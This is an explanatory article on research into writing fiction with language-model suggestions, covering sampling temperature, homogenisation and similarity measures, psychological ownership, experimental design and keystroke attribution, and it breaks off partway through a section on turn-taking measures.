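# Do AI-suggested sentences change creative writing? Similarity, authorship and ownership in co-writing experiments

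## What it means to write with suggested sentences

In co-writing with a language model, a person and the model both contribute words or ideas, and the person decides what stays. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People co-write emails, essays, advertising slogans and fiction this way. Researchers studying fiction mostly ask whether the model changes the words a writer uses, whether it makes different writers' stories more alike, and whether writers still feel that the finished story is theirs.

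*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) gave writers story openings from an online forum, including "The 92nd little pig built a house out of depleted uranium." A writer might add that the pig is too clever to live in a house that would poison him, and then get stuck. She presses a key, and five possible next sentences appear below the cursor. In one, the pig lives in the basement, and in another he moves a couple of miles away. She can accept a sentence as it is, accept it and rewrite half of it, or ignore all five and keep typing, and she can ask for suggestions again later.

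Each of the five sentences is a suggestion, meaning text that a model offers during the task and that the writer may take, change or ignore. Each is also a continuation, because it carries on from the last words on the page. Other suggestions, such as a list of plot ideas or a new version of a paragraph the writer has finished, are not continuations.

### Where the next sentence comes from

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a model learns to predict probable next tokens from the text before them, as Draxler, Werner and colleagues explain in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023). Given text about the pig and his house, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token at random, favoring the more probable ones, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats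 this until the sentence ends.

The random draw, called sampling, is why one opening can yield five different sentences. Small differences also grow, because once the model has drawn "hut", it bases every later prediction on a story with a hut in it.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If *p* is the probability of a token and *T* is the temperature, the software raises *p* to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results to add up to one. In an invented example, the text so far is "So he built a little" and the model gives "hut" 60%, "shed" 30% and "spaceship" 10%. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.3, "hut" rises to about 91%, "shed" falls to 9%, and "spaceship" comes up about once in four hundred draws. At 2, the three get roughly 47%, 33% and 19%.

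Lee and colleagues ran their model at temperatures of 0.2 to 0.3, which make its output less random, and of 0.75 to 0.9, which make it more random. They also varied a setting that discourages repeated words. At low temperatures, the suggestions nearly always had the pig build himself a small hut or shed by the house. At high temperatures, he moved away, or put up a shack, painted it and planted flowers. *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of professional writers, summarises an older experiment in which less random suggestions fitted better with the writer's existing text, while more random ones introduced more new material.

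### Base models and feedback-tuned models

Temperature only adjusts the probabilities the model produces, and those depend on training. Developers train a base model only to predict text. It continues documents rather than following instructions, so it may respond to "write a story about a pig" with another writing exercise, since exercises often come in lists. A feedback-tuned model, such as a chat assistant, is a base model trained further on judgements of its answers. Developers usually train it first on instructions paired with good answers, then on pairs of answers with the better one marked, and often then reward it for answers that pass an automatic check.

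The extra training tends to make stories better but less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish every training stage. They had each version write sixteen texts for each story prompt and estimated how many of the sixteen were really different. The estimate was about 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the tuned versions. The tuned stories still won more than 97% of head-to-head comparisons against the base model's, but the judge was another language model, so this is weak evidence about what human readers would like.

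Stories written by language models can be very similar. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by asking four current models for a story with no further guidance. At least one of the same eleven words appeared in 88.3% of them. About half had a lighthouse, and over a quarter had a character named Elias.

Even when a model continues a story someone else has begun, its writing is less distinctive than one might hope. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut off more than 3,000 human stories partway and had the base and tuned versions of one model finish them. Human authors in *The New Yorker* dwell on a subject for a while and then jump. On a measure of that unevenness, the base model scored 8% below the humans and the fully tuned model about 22% below. Strong emotion also gave way to neutral sentences. The human stories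 came from three sources with quite different styles, and more than 90% of that difference disappeared in the tuned model's continuations. However, the base model received only the story, while the tuned versions also received an instruction, so the first step of the comparison, from base to tuned, mixes the effect of training with the effect of the instruction.

Researchers disagree about whether tuning causes the narrowing or only brings it out. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave a base model the start of a metaphor about time and got comparisons ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same line, 87% of the answers compared time to a river. The favourite answer was therefore already in the base model, and talking like an assistant was enough to bring it out. They tested only metaphors on five topics, so the result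 may not extend to plots. Tuning also does not always narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some tuned models produce more varied text than the texts they are supposed to match.

Two writers who give the same assistant similar openings will often get similar suggestions. How this affects their stories depends on what they do with those suggestions.

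### From retrieved sentences to chat assistants

Programs that supply the next sentence of a story are older than large language models. *Open Domain Collaborative Storytelling with Say Anything* (Swanson and Gordon, 2009) presented a system that took the sentences a person had written and searched millions of weblog stories for a fitting next one. The writer could take the plot anywhere. Each sentence the system supplied had been written by a stranger about their own life.

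Gordon went on to build Creative Help with Melissa Roemmele. A writer typed the word "help" between two backslashes and got a suggested sentence to edit. At first this program also retrieved its sentences from a collection of stories. By 2018, when they published *Automated Assistance for Creative Writing with an RNN Language Model*, Roemmele and Gordon had replaced the search with a small neural network that generated new sentences word by word. The main weakness of these suggestions was their coherence.

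OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), both first released as base models, produced far more fluent continuations than earlier systems, and products such as the text adventure game AI Dungeon soon followed. Most early experiments on co-written stories use these two models or close relatives, usually in a plain text editor that offers suggestions on request.

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a writer could describe a story and receive all of it, then ask for a darker ending. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes drafting, continuation and revision as available on demand, and the system it tests can also adapt its suggestions to a sample of the writer's own prose. A writer in a 2021 experiment got a sentence or so at a time from a model that could only continue the text, whereas a writer in 2026 can ask a feedback-tuned model to do as much or as little as she wants. Findings from the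 older setting may therefore not hold for the newer one.

### Effects that can come apart

A model can influence a text in several ways. The share of the final text that it wrote is worth measuring, but at least three other things can change, and they need not change together.

A suggestion can change what a person writes next without help. In one of the stories Lee and colleagues collected, a shapeshifter keeps dating the same unsuspecting woman. The writer accepted a suggested sentence that introduced the woman's asthma specialist, "Dr. John", then wrote, unaided, a scheme in which the shapeshifter gets a job at the clinic, shadows Dr. John and takes over his patients when he goes on holiday. A word count would attribute only one sentence to the model, even though the plot depends on it.

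Different writers' stories can also become more alike than they would have been without the model, which is called homogenisation. The term describes a group of texts, not a single one. Each of a hundred stories may seem fresh to a reader who sees only that one, even if the hundred have little collective diversity, meaning that they differ little from one another. Researchers measure homogenisation with similarity scores.

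And the writer's feeling that the story is hers can weaken, whatever has happened to the words.

Suppose Ana and Ben, who have never met, both get the uranium house prompt and ask the AI for help. It suggests to each of them that the pig builds a hut next door. Both dismiss the suggestion as dull, but each then writes a scene, entirely in their own words, in which the pig builds a hut next door. Neither story contains any of the AI's words, and Ana and Ben will both truthfully say that they wrote every line, but the stories share a plot turn that they may well not have shared otherwise. Carla accepts the AI's sentence about the painted shack and the flowers. Her story does contain the AI's words, but it may resemble nobody else's, and she may feel a little uneasy about putting her name to it.

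The person can also supply the plot while the machine writes all the words. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024), people wrote prompts of different lengths, and a model wrote a short story from each one. People who had to write longer prompts put more of the plot into them and felt more strongly that the story was theirs, though less strongly than when they wrote one alone. So the feeling of ownership does not depend only on how many of the words a person wrote.

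### Ownership, authorship and voice

In *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, Pierce, Dirks and Kostova define psychological ownership as the state in which a person feels that something, or a piece of it, is "theirs". People can feel this about things other than physical objects. The paper cites observations of young children who believed that a nursery rhyme belonged to them because they had heard it first, and that nobody else could sing it without permission. The feeling is separate from legal ownership, so a writer can hold the copyright in a story without feeling that it is theirs. Psychologists usually trace the feeling to control over the thing and to the time, effort and sense of self that a person has put into it. If so, accepting a suggested sentence is likely to weaken the feeling, since it takes only one keystroke. Researchers measure psychological ownership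 by questionnaire, often by asking people to rate statements about how personal the text feels or how much it feels like their own.

Declared authorship is whom the writer names as author when presenting the text to others, for instance in a byline. Draxler and colleagues found that people who sent postcards written for them by a model did not regard themselves as the owners of the text, yet tended not to credit the AI. The researchers call this the AI Ghostwriter Effect, after human ghostwriters, whose names stay off the cover. A byline is therefore poor evidence of whether the person named feels they own the text, and a study has to ask about declared authorship and felt ownership separately to measure both.

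Matsuda (2011), in *Voice in Digital Discourse*, defines voice as the combined effect of the features of language and presentation that a writer chooses, knowingly or not, from those their society makes available. He also describes it more plainly as "the quality that makes impersonation or 'mimicking' possible." A comedian can impersonate a politician, for example, because the politician has habits of speech to copy. Writing scholars disagree about where voice is found. Amicucci and Neely (2020), in *Knowing Students and Hearing Their Voices in Writing*, trace a shift from theories that place it in the writer, as an authentic self, to theories that place it in features of the text, and then to theories that place it in the interaction between writer, text and reader. This disagreement affects how researchers study voice in co-writing. Those who place it in the text can compare word choices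 by computer, those who place it in the writer have to ask the writer, and those who think it depends on a reader have to recruit readers.

Voice differs from ownership because it concerns how a text sounds. A politician can deliver a speech under their own name, written in their voice by a speechwriter, without feeling that any of it is theirs. Voice also differs from satisfaction with the result. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment with essays, not stories, in which people who relied heavily on a model rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without one, but were about as satisfied with them.

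## How the experiments are designed and how similarity is measured

To say that a model changed a story, a researcher needs to know what the story would have been like without the model. Nobody can observe that, so experiments compare the story with stories by other people or with other stories by the same person. Ordinary decisions about recruitment, pay and timing can spoil the comparison. Researchers also need a way to score numerically how alike two stories are.

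### Different people or the same person

The simplest design randomly assigns people to write with or without a model. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, did this with 200 people who each wrote a story of 250 to 350 words. Half had a chat assistant next to the text editor and half had only the editor. Within each half, 50 people expected a bonus for originality and 50 expected one for technical quality. Because nobody writes both with and without the model, using it can't affect anyone's unassisted writing. However, people differ a lot as writers, and a few unusual ones can shift the average of a group of 50, so small effects are hard to detect.

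The alternative is to have each person write under every condition. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers to write argumentative essays rather than stories. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with a base model and one with a feedback-tuned model. Comparing each person's essays with one another removes much of the effect of differences in writing skill. The three essays had different topics so that writers wouldn't repeat their own opinions.

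The weakness of this design is carry-over from one condition to the next. Padmakumar and He randomised the order of the three conditions, which stops practice or tiredness from always favouring the same one. But if all orders are equally common, at least two thirds of the unassisted essays came from people who had already written with a model that day. If any of them had picked up the model's habits, their unassisted essays would look a little like assisted ones, and the measured effect would be too small.

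Roemmele (2021), in *Inspiration through Observation*, used a fixed order instead. She gave 23 people sets of three words, such as "shoulders", "waves" and "color", and asked for two sentences containing each set. Then she showed them five machine-written examples for the same words and asked for two more sentences. Because everyone wrote before seeing the examples, the examples could not affect the first round. But the second round may have been better simply because people had practised, or worse because they had used up their obvious ideas. Roemmele raised the practice objection herself, and found that the later sentences had moved slightly closer in meaning to the examples. That is evidence that the examples influenced people, but practice may also have helped. A second group that wrote both rounds without examples would have separated the two effects.

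The timing of AI access also matters. Jo and Raghavan gave everybody up to five minutes to outline a story before any AI was available, to isolate the model's effect on style and execution. The outlines also let them check that the groups were about equally varied at the start. So their experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the model supplies the original idea. They also told everyone to write in the first person, keep the events within one day, and centre the story on a decision or dilemma, which makes everybody's stories more alike, with or without a model.

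### Writers, pay and time limits

Most participants are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Lee and colleagues tried out 201 Mechanical Turk workers, approved 100 and ended up with 63. Padmakumar and He used Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and took only native English speakers with experience in writing or copyediting. They warn that their results may not extend to students or second-language writers, who have other reasons for wanting help. These studies also provide little evidence about novelists. A professional with a strong style may reject suggestions that a crowd worker would accept, but their writing could also lose more of its individuality if they accept them.

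Crowd workers usually earn a flat fee per task, so they can raise their hourly wage by accepting whatever the model offers. Lee and colleagues paid $2.50 a session and required at least ten minutes of writing. The average story session lasted 11.6 minutes, so many writers probably stopped soon after reaching the minimum. Padmakumar and He paid $20 an hour for time worked, which removes the reward for rushing. Jo and Raghavan argue that experiments with weak incentives probably overstate homogenisation, because in real life people often want to stand out. They paid $5 for about 25 minutes and promised bonuses. Everyone who finished got the same extra dollar, but nobody knew that while writing. They told their originality group to imagine a competition with thousands of entries, which is also unlike the normal situation of someone writing a story.

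Time limits have a similar effect. A writer with twenty minutes, unlike a novelist working over two years, has little chance to set a draft aside and rework it. Jo and Raghavan saved each text every five seconds and found that assisted stories became less alike as the session went on. The homogenising effect would therefore probably have been larger with a shorter limit and smaller with a longer one.

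Researchers must also decide whether to require people to use the model. If using it is optional, some people in the assisted group will ignore it, and the group average will mix users with non-users. Padmakumar and He required at least five requests for suggestions per essay and told writers that more was better, although writers could reject every suggestion. Jo and Raghavan required a single message to the assistant. Compulsory requests make an effect easier to find, but the number of requests then no longer shows how much help people want. The acceptance rate is also hard to interpret, since it includes requests made only to meet the quota.

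### Participants who secretly use AI

Since ChatGPT's release, some participants assigned to write without AI may have used it anyway. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes participants' behaviour ranging from polishing their grammar with a model to having an AI agent complete the whole study in their browser.

Estimates of how often online participants use AI tools on their own vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected AI use in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They suspected no one in the Prolific group they had asked not to use AI. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use but made the answers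 worse. They could not confirm any individual case, and people may cheat less when writing stories, which is less dull than answering survey questions. Still, a rate of 80% would ruin a co-writing experiment. Roemmele, and Lee and colleagues, also used Mechanical Turk, but they collected their data before ChatGPT existed.

Suppose 30% of the unassisted group secretly use the same model as the assisted group. Homogenisation is measured by comparing pairs of stories, and about 9% of the unassisted group's pairs (0.3 × 0.3) would contain two secret users. If a secret user's story is as similar to an honest writer's story as two honest writers' stories are to each other, the experiment underestimates the gap between the groups by 9%. If the similarity of these mixed pairs is halfway between that of honest pairs and AI pairs, it underestimates the gap by 30%. With 80% secret users, the underestimate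 is 64% to 80%.

Trying to remove participants who secretly used AI can bias the result the other way. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers, most often because of the writing style, and about a third of the 44 relied on similarities between different workers' answers. If researchers studying homogenisation exclude supposedly unassisted stories because they resemble each other or sound like AI, the remaining stories will be more varied and less like AI, whether or not the excluded writers used it.

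In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), stories passed through several people or AI agents in turn. The researchers excluded 40 of the 467 stories they collected. Some of these exclusions seem sound, because the writers admitted using AI or the text appeared without any typing. The researchers also excluded off-prompt stories about a dragon or a world without pain, because several participants had independently submitted such stories. They were probably right to be suspicious, but this rule removes similar texts from a study that measures similarity.

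Preventing cheating is better than detecting it afterwards. Jo and Raghavan made people work in full-screen mode, blocked pasting from outside, and ended the session after five attempts to leave the window. They also checked the saved snapshots for people who typed with almost no pauses or corrections, and excluded one participant. A determined participant could still copy a story from a phone and pause now and then to avoid detection. Participants also received a warning after every 30 seconds without mouse or keyboard activity and lost their work after six warnings, so a writer who stopped to think for too long could be removed. Jo and Raghavan admit that they banned some people who were making an honest effort.

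Researchers also sometimes find cheating in experiments that supply an AI. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), participants were supposed to use only the suggestions in the study's interface, but the researchers concluded that much of the pasted text had probably come from outside models. This weakens any claim about how a particular model affected the writing.

### The age of the model

Roemmele used a small version of GPT-2, and Lee and colleagues used GPT-3. Padmakumar and He collected their essays in 2023 with a GPT-3 base model and text-davinci-003, an early feedback-tuned model. Each model's suggestions were at most 30 tokens long, or roughly twenty words. Li and colleagues published in 2026 but used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. Jo and Raghavan gave their writers GPT-5 mini. All of these models are behind the strongest publicly available ones in late 2026, GPT-5 mini by one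 generation and GPT-2 and GPT-3 by several.

It isn't obvious which way using older models biases the results, so the figures can't simply be adjusted up or down for current models. Writers using a current model might keep more of its text because better suggestions are easier to accept, but they can also ask it to "make this stranger" or "stop ending on a hopeful note". Experiments with old models are most useful for testing mechanisms, such as whether people borrow ideas from sentences they have rejected.

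The similarity of AI-generated text depends on the model's settings as well as the model itself. Padmakumar and He set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.9 so that the suggestions would not be artificially alike. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and the same random seed every time, so the software always started its random draws from the same point. When they repeated the all-AI condition at a temperature of 1 with fresh seeds, the stories became more varied, though still less varied than the human ones.

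### Three ways to score a group of texts

Suppose we have a set of stories, all written to the same prompt under the same condition. The homogenisation score of one story is its average similarity to all the others:

score(*i*) = [sum of sim(*i*, *j*) over every other story *j*] / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of stories and sim is any measure of how similar two texts are. The average of these scores is the homogenisation of the whole set. Padmakumar and He compute it separately for each topic, because two essays about college athletes will share words whether or not a model was used.

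One common choice for sim is Rouge-L. Find the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If it has *L* words and the texts have *a* and *b* words, then

Rouge-L = 2*L* / (*a* + *b*)

so identical texts get 1 and texts with no words in common get 0.

The second approach ignores pairs and looks at the pooled text of the whole group:

diversity = number of unique units / total number of units

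A unit can be a word, a sequence of several words, or an idea. If everyone writes the same thing, the number of unique units barely grows as texts are added, so the ratio of unique units to total units is small.

The third approach uses embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists *u* and *v* is cosine similarity: multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the length of *u* times the length of *v*, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lists that point in the same direction get 1. Then

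diversity = 1 − average embedding similarity

Li and colleagues use this formula, comparing each story only with stories from the same prompt, condition and stage of revision.

Suppose three writers each finish a story in six words. The first writes "the dog ran to the barn", the second "the dog slept in the barn", and the third "a storm tore off our roof". The first two endings share four words in the same order, "the dog … the barn", so their Rouge-L is 8/12, or 0.67. Neither shares a word with the third. The first two writers each get a homogenisation score of (0.67 + 0) / 2 = 0.33, the third gets 0, and the average is 0.22. Of the 18 words, 13 are distinct.

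Suppose the third writer asks the model for help and accepts "the dog hid in the barn". This ending shares four words in the same order with the first ending and five with the second.

| | Third writer's own ending | Third writer takes the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| First writer's score | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Second writer's score | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Third writer's score | 0 | 0.75 |
| Mean score | 0.22 | 0.72 |
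| Unique words | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

Accepting one sentence more than tripled the group's similarity. Both measures agree here because the example is tiny and the suggestion matches what the others had already written. If the model had suggested "a whale sang beneath the ice", accepting it would have left the group almost as varied as before.

### Problems with the scores

Embedding models tend to rate nearly all texts as similar. Roemmele's averages were all near 0.92, whether or not the writers had seen the examples. This happens when the lists of numbers that represent the texts have a large part in common. For example, the lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second entries, but their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, because the shared 10 dominates. A similarity of 0.92 may mean very little on its own, and a difference of 0.002 may be either noise or a large share of the range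 that the scores actually cover. Scores that share a scale from 0 to 1 can also have quite different baselines. In Padmakumar and He, unassisted essays on the same topic scored about 0.15 on Rouge-L and about 0.60 on BertScore, which compares words by their embeddings.

Jo and Raghavan measure similarity against two reference points, the similarity of unassisted stories and the similarity of the AI's first full drafts. They then calculate how much of the gap between the two remains in the final assisted stories. If unassisted stories score 0.90, AI drafts 0.95 and final assisted stories 0.92, then 0.02 of the original 0.05 remains, or 40%. Another embedding model might give 0.20, 0.60 and 0.36 for the same texts, and the result would still be 40%. The method becomes unreliable when the AI drafts are hardly more alike than the unassisted stories, because it then divides by a number close to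 zero.

Different embedding models can give opposite results. Jo and Raghavan ran seven of them on the same stories. Among writers rewarded for originality, five models rated the assisted stories as more alike than the unassisted ones, by between 0.004 and 0.059, and the other two rated them as less alike, by 0.005 and 0.033. Part of the disagreement is legitimate, since some of these models are built to capture style and others mostly capture content. But a researcher who tried all seven and reported only one could support either conclusion. Jo and Raghavan guarded against this well by publicly registering their measures in advance and reporting every one. However, their tests were one-sided, so they could show that AI makes texts more alike but, as they acknowledge, not that it makes them less alike.

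Text length also affects the share of unique words, which falls as a text gets longer and repeats common words more often. Our first ending alone has 5 unique words out of 6, while a whole novel would have a tiny share. In the unassisted essays of Padmakumar and He, about 12% of single words were unique but 99% of five-word runs were, so the choice of unit largely determines whether a difference can appear. Length also affects Rouge-L. If one text copies another word for word and then continues to twice the length, the score is only 0.67, the same as for the dog that ran and the dog that slept. Jo and Raghavan avoid much of this by asking for stories within a narrow word range.

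Padmakumar and He had a language model summarise each essay into a list of key points and compared the lists instead of the full texts, because word-matching scores become less reliable for long texts. This gets closer to comparing ideas, but the model's rewording could erase some real differences. The result also depends on when two key points count as the same idea. In the unassisted essays, 98% of key points were unique under the strictest rule for merging them and 54% under the loosest, which is why Padmakumar and He reported results for four cut-offs.

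Finally, paraphrase can be mistaken for diversity. "The hound sprinted toward the stable" describes nearly the same event as "the dog ran to the barn", but their Rouge-L score is only 0.33 because the only words they share are "the … the". Embeddings are meant to solve this problem but do so only partly. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, stories that AI agents revised twice became slightly more diverse (by 0.024) on the embedding measure. According to labels assigned by another language model, the agents had mostly reworded and elaborated, while human revisers more often dropped or transformed parts of the plot. Li and colleagues conclude that the extra diversity was largely superficial.

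### Overlapping pairs and repeated writers

In the example with the dog, the first two writers' scores rose sharply when the third writer accepted a suggestion, though neither had changed a word. Each score depends on everybody else's text, but standard significance tests, such as the t-test, treat each score as a separate piece of evidence. They will therefore make the results look more certain than they are.

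Jo and Raghavan use a jackknife, which removes one writer at a time and recalculates the group average to see how much it moves. With the original three endings, removing the storm raises the average from 0.22 to 0.67, and removing either dog lowers it to 0. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off, is 0.44. If we wrongly treat the three scores as independent, we get 0.11. For a group of *n* texts, the jackknife figure is 2(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 2) times the naive one, which is 4 times for three texts, 2.25 for ten, and about 2 for fifty or more. So an analysis that ignores the overlap will typically report a standard error about half as large as it should be.

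This affects Padmakumar and He, who used ordinary t-tests on their homogenisation scores. With ten essays per group on each topic, a difference that looked like two and a half standard errors would really be about 1.1, which is not convincing evidence. Their main comparisons pool all ten topics, and differences between topics also inflate the ordinary standard error, so it is harder to say how far off those are. For their measures of unique key points they used a permutation test, which is safer. They shuffled the essays between two conditions 1,000 times, recalculated the diversity of each shuffled group, and counted how often chance alone produced a gap larger than the real one. Because each shuffle recalculates the entire score, overlapping pairs do not distort the result.

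Padmakumar and He's 300 essays came from only 38 people, a problem the permutation test doesn't solve. One eccentric writer could contribute up to nine essays. They point out that no writer appears in more than one condition on the same topic, so their topic-by-topic tests avoid comparing people with themselves, but each of those tests has only ten essays per condition. The stories that Lee and colleagues collected have more of this repetition, with 58 people writing 830 stories, up to five each on the same prompt. Two stories by one person on the same prompt may well be alike because that person always writes the same kind of story, so it would be a mistake to count the pair as evidence about the language model. The usual fix is to use a statistical model that gives each writer their own baseline, or to compare only stories by different people.

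### Tracing words to the person or the model

Researchers cannot tell from similarity scores who wrote the similar parts, so they use a keystroke log. The editor that Lee and colleagues built records every event in a session, including each letter typed, deletion, request for a suggestion and accepted suggestion, along with the time and whether the person or the system caused it. By replaying the log, a researcher can label every character in the final text as the person's or the model's.

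If a writer accepts "the dog hid in the barn" and changes "dog" to "goat", the model has supplied 15 of the new sentence's 19 letters, or 79%. Researchers can calculate this share exactly from the log, but they often want to attribute whole words or ideas, which requires a rule. Padmakumar and He assign a key point to the model if the model wrote more than half the characters of the sentence that best matches it, so they would attribute the idea of a goat in the barn entirely to the model.

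Jo and Raghavan needed a different method, because their participants could paste from a chat and rewrite freely. They looked for runs of ten tokens in the final story that also appeared in something the assistant had written, and left out any run that the participant had typed first in the request. Under this strict test, a writer who kept an AI draft but changed one token in every ten would score zero, so they also built a looser version, which counts a sentence as the assistant's if its embedding is close enough to that of a sentence the assistant wrote. For the stories, the two versions had a correlation of at least 0.94, so most people who used the AI's text did not reword it much.

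None of these methods can reliably trace a borrowed idea. Ana and Ben wrote their hut scenes after dismissing the model's suggestion of a hut, but a log would count every character of those scenes as theirs. When a model writes up a person's detailed plot, the error is reversed, and the log counts almost everything as the model's.

Lee and colleagues looked for some borrowed ideas by tracking names. If an accepted suggestion introduced a person or place that was not yet in the text, such as the asthma specialist Dr. John, they checked whether the writer used the name again later. They say this probably undercounts the model's influence. Most ideas don't have a name, a writer may later refer to Dr. John as "he", and the test only looks at suggestions that people accepted. I would add that it can also overcount, though to a lesser extent, since anyone who continues a scene with Dr. John in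 it will need to mention him.

### Asking readers about quality

A group of stories can become more alike while each one gets better, so most studies also measure quality. Psychologists often rate creativity with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Judges independently rate how creative each piece is overall, rather than scoring separate features, and the researcher averages their ratings. The technique is based on the idea that people can recognise creativity more reliably than they can define it. Researchers use questionnaires to measure how writers themselves feel about the text.

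Li and colleagues followed this approach with 227 raters from Prolific. Each rater read eight stories, and four raters scored each story from 1 to 7. The raters knew that any story might be by a person or an AI, but not which. They could not move on from a page until 45 seconds had passed. Besides overall creativity, they rated qualities such as originality and coherence, so that the researchers could see what might explain the overall creativity scores.

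Each story got only four ratings, and the raters were not experts, whereas Amabile's technique normally relies on judges who know the field. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that expert ratings are more reliable, but defend their choice by saying that ordinary readers judge most everyday writing. That seems fair for measuring whether people will enjoy a story but less convincing for measuring originality, because someone who has read fewer stories is less likely to notice a cliché. Longer stories also got higher creativity ratings, so the researchers adjusted for length. This is sensible, but if a model helps partly by adding detail, the adjustment removes some of that benefit from the results.

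Roemmele asked readers to choose between sentences instead of scoring them. Each reader saw three sentences built on the same three words: one that a person wrote before seeing the examples, one that the same person wrote afterwards, and one by the machine. The reader picked the one whose story they most wanted to read. Choosing is easier than scoring, and it avoids the problem that people use the same scale differently. But a choice only compares the three sentences, which could all be dull. The 1,744 votes also overlap, because they concern just 218 sentences from before the examples and 218 from after, all by the same 23 people, and each sentence appeared in several comparisons.

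Some researchers now use a language model as the judge. Jo and Raghavan had GPT-6-Luna grade each story's organisation and technique three times and took the median grade. The three runs agreed well, but consistent grades can still be poor ones, so a person also graded 40 of the stories as a check. They did not ask the model to judge creativity and told it to ignore originality, so their quality score is narrower than a reader's overall impression. A dull story with flawless grammar and a clear ending could get full marks.

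## Recorded writing sessions: what writers do with the suggestions

Researchers were already recording what writers did with suggested sentences when the sentences were still poor. In *Automated Assistance for Creative Writing with an RNN Language Model*, 139 people wrote stories on any topic and could ask Roemmele and Gordon's program for a next sentence at any point. The program had learned from about 8,000 works of fiction. The website randomly assigned each writer a temperature of 0.6 or 1.0; the lower setting makes the sentences more predictable. On five-point scales, writers with the lower setting rated the sentences as more coherent with their story (2.46 against 1.97) and more helpful (3.20 against 2.43), and said the sentences influenced their writing more (3.59 against 2.60). The more random sentences scored slightly higher for originality, but the difference could be due to chance.

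Roemmele and Gordon also compared each suggested sentence with the writer's edited version. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, the average was 0.75 at the lower temperature and 0.64 at the higher one. They took light editing as a sign that a sentence had helped, but acknowledged that a writer may rewrite a sentence heavily because it gave her an idea. Later studies that count edits have the same problem.

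In *Creative Writing with a Machine in the Loop* (2018), Clark, Ross and colleagues had people write a ten-sentence story about an uncaptioned cartoon from *The New Yorker*. The writer supplied the first sentence, then took turns with a program trained on adventure novels, which put its sentences into the text box. Writers could edit or delete each of the program's sentences, but they had to do something with it before moving on. Other participants wrote alone for comparison. Writers who worked with the program enjoyed the process and found it helpful, but their stories were not reliably better than those written alone.

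### Stories written with GPT-3

Lee and colleagues built CoAuthor so that other researchers could reuse it. Their 63 writers produced 830 stories and 615 argumentative essays with GPT-3, 1,445 texts in all. The log saves the full text at every logged event, and anyone can replay a session on the project's website.

The stories averaged 446 words. Writers asked for suggestions an average of 12.8 times per story, accepted one 75.7% of the time, and typed 72.7% of the final text. The essays were shorter (380 words) and their writers accepted suggestions less often (67.6%), but they typed almost the same share of the text (72.5%).

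By these averages, GPT-3 supplied roughly 120 words of a typical story, in nine or ten accepted sentences. The acceptance rate overstates how readily writers took suggestions. Each request returned up to five sentences and counted as accepted if the writer took one of them, so writers turned down most of the sentences they saw.

However, the instructions pushed people to use the model. The recruitment notice told anyone who preferred to write alone, or to let the AI write everything, not to take part. In the qualifying round, Lee and colleagues disqualified people who never asked for a suggestion. At the end, writers ticked a box to confirm that they had co-written the story with the AI. The 76% and the 73% therefore describe people who had agreed to co-write, and the data leave out writers who would normally have ignored the model.

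### Names borrowed from suggestions

Lee and colleagues also counted how often writers reused names that, like Dr. John, had come from an accepted suggestion. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions contained a new name, and writers reused 20% of those names later. In the essays, 7% contained a new name, and writers reused 14% of them. One writer, who had been trying to name a stereotypical rich jock, was delighted by the suggestion "Chadwick".

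Multiplying these figures gives about one reused name for every 38 accepted suggestions, or one for every four stories. That is a small number, but Lee and colleagues don't give a baseline for how often writers reuse names they invented themselves. If that rate were also about 20%, writers would be as likely to reuse a name from the model as one of their own.

New names appeared in 15% of accepted GPT-3 suggestions at the more random settings and 10% at the less random settings. Writers reused these names at about the same rate in both cases (19% and 22%, within the margin of error), so randomness apparently did not change how willing they were to build on new material.

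*Reactive Writers* (2026), which studied essays rather than stories, found more influence by tracking topics instead of names. It excluded all text that writers had accepted from the AI. Each suggestion a person saw on a topic was associated with about two more words of their own on that topic. The odds of a topic appearing in an essay were about four times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it. A topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays would then appear in about 50%. Some of this association may run the other way, because a model that continues a text tends to suggest topics the writer is already heading towards.

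### How evenly writers and the model took turns

Lee and colleagues adapted two measures from research on students who write in pairs. The first, equality, compares the number of separate runs of typing (*H*) with the number of accepted suggestions (*M*):

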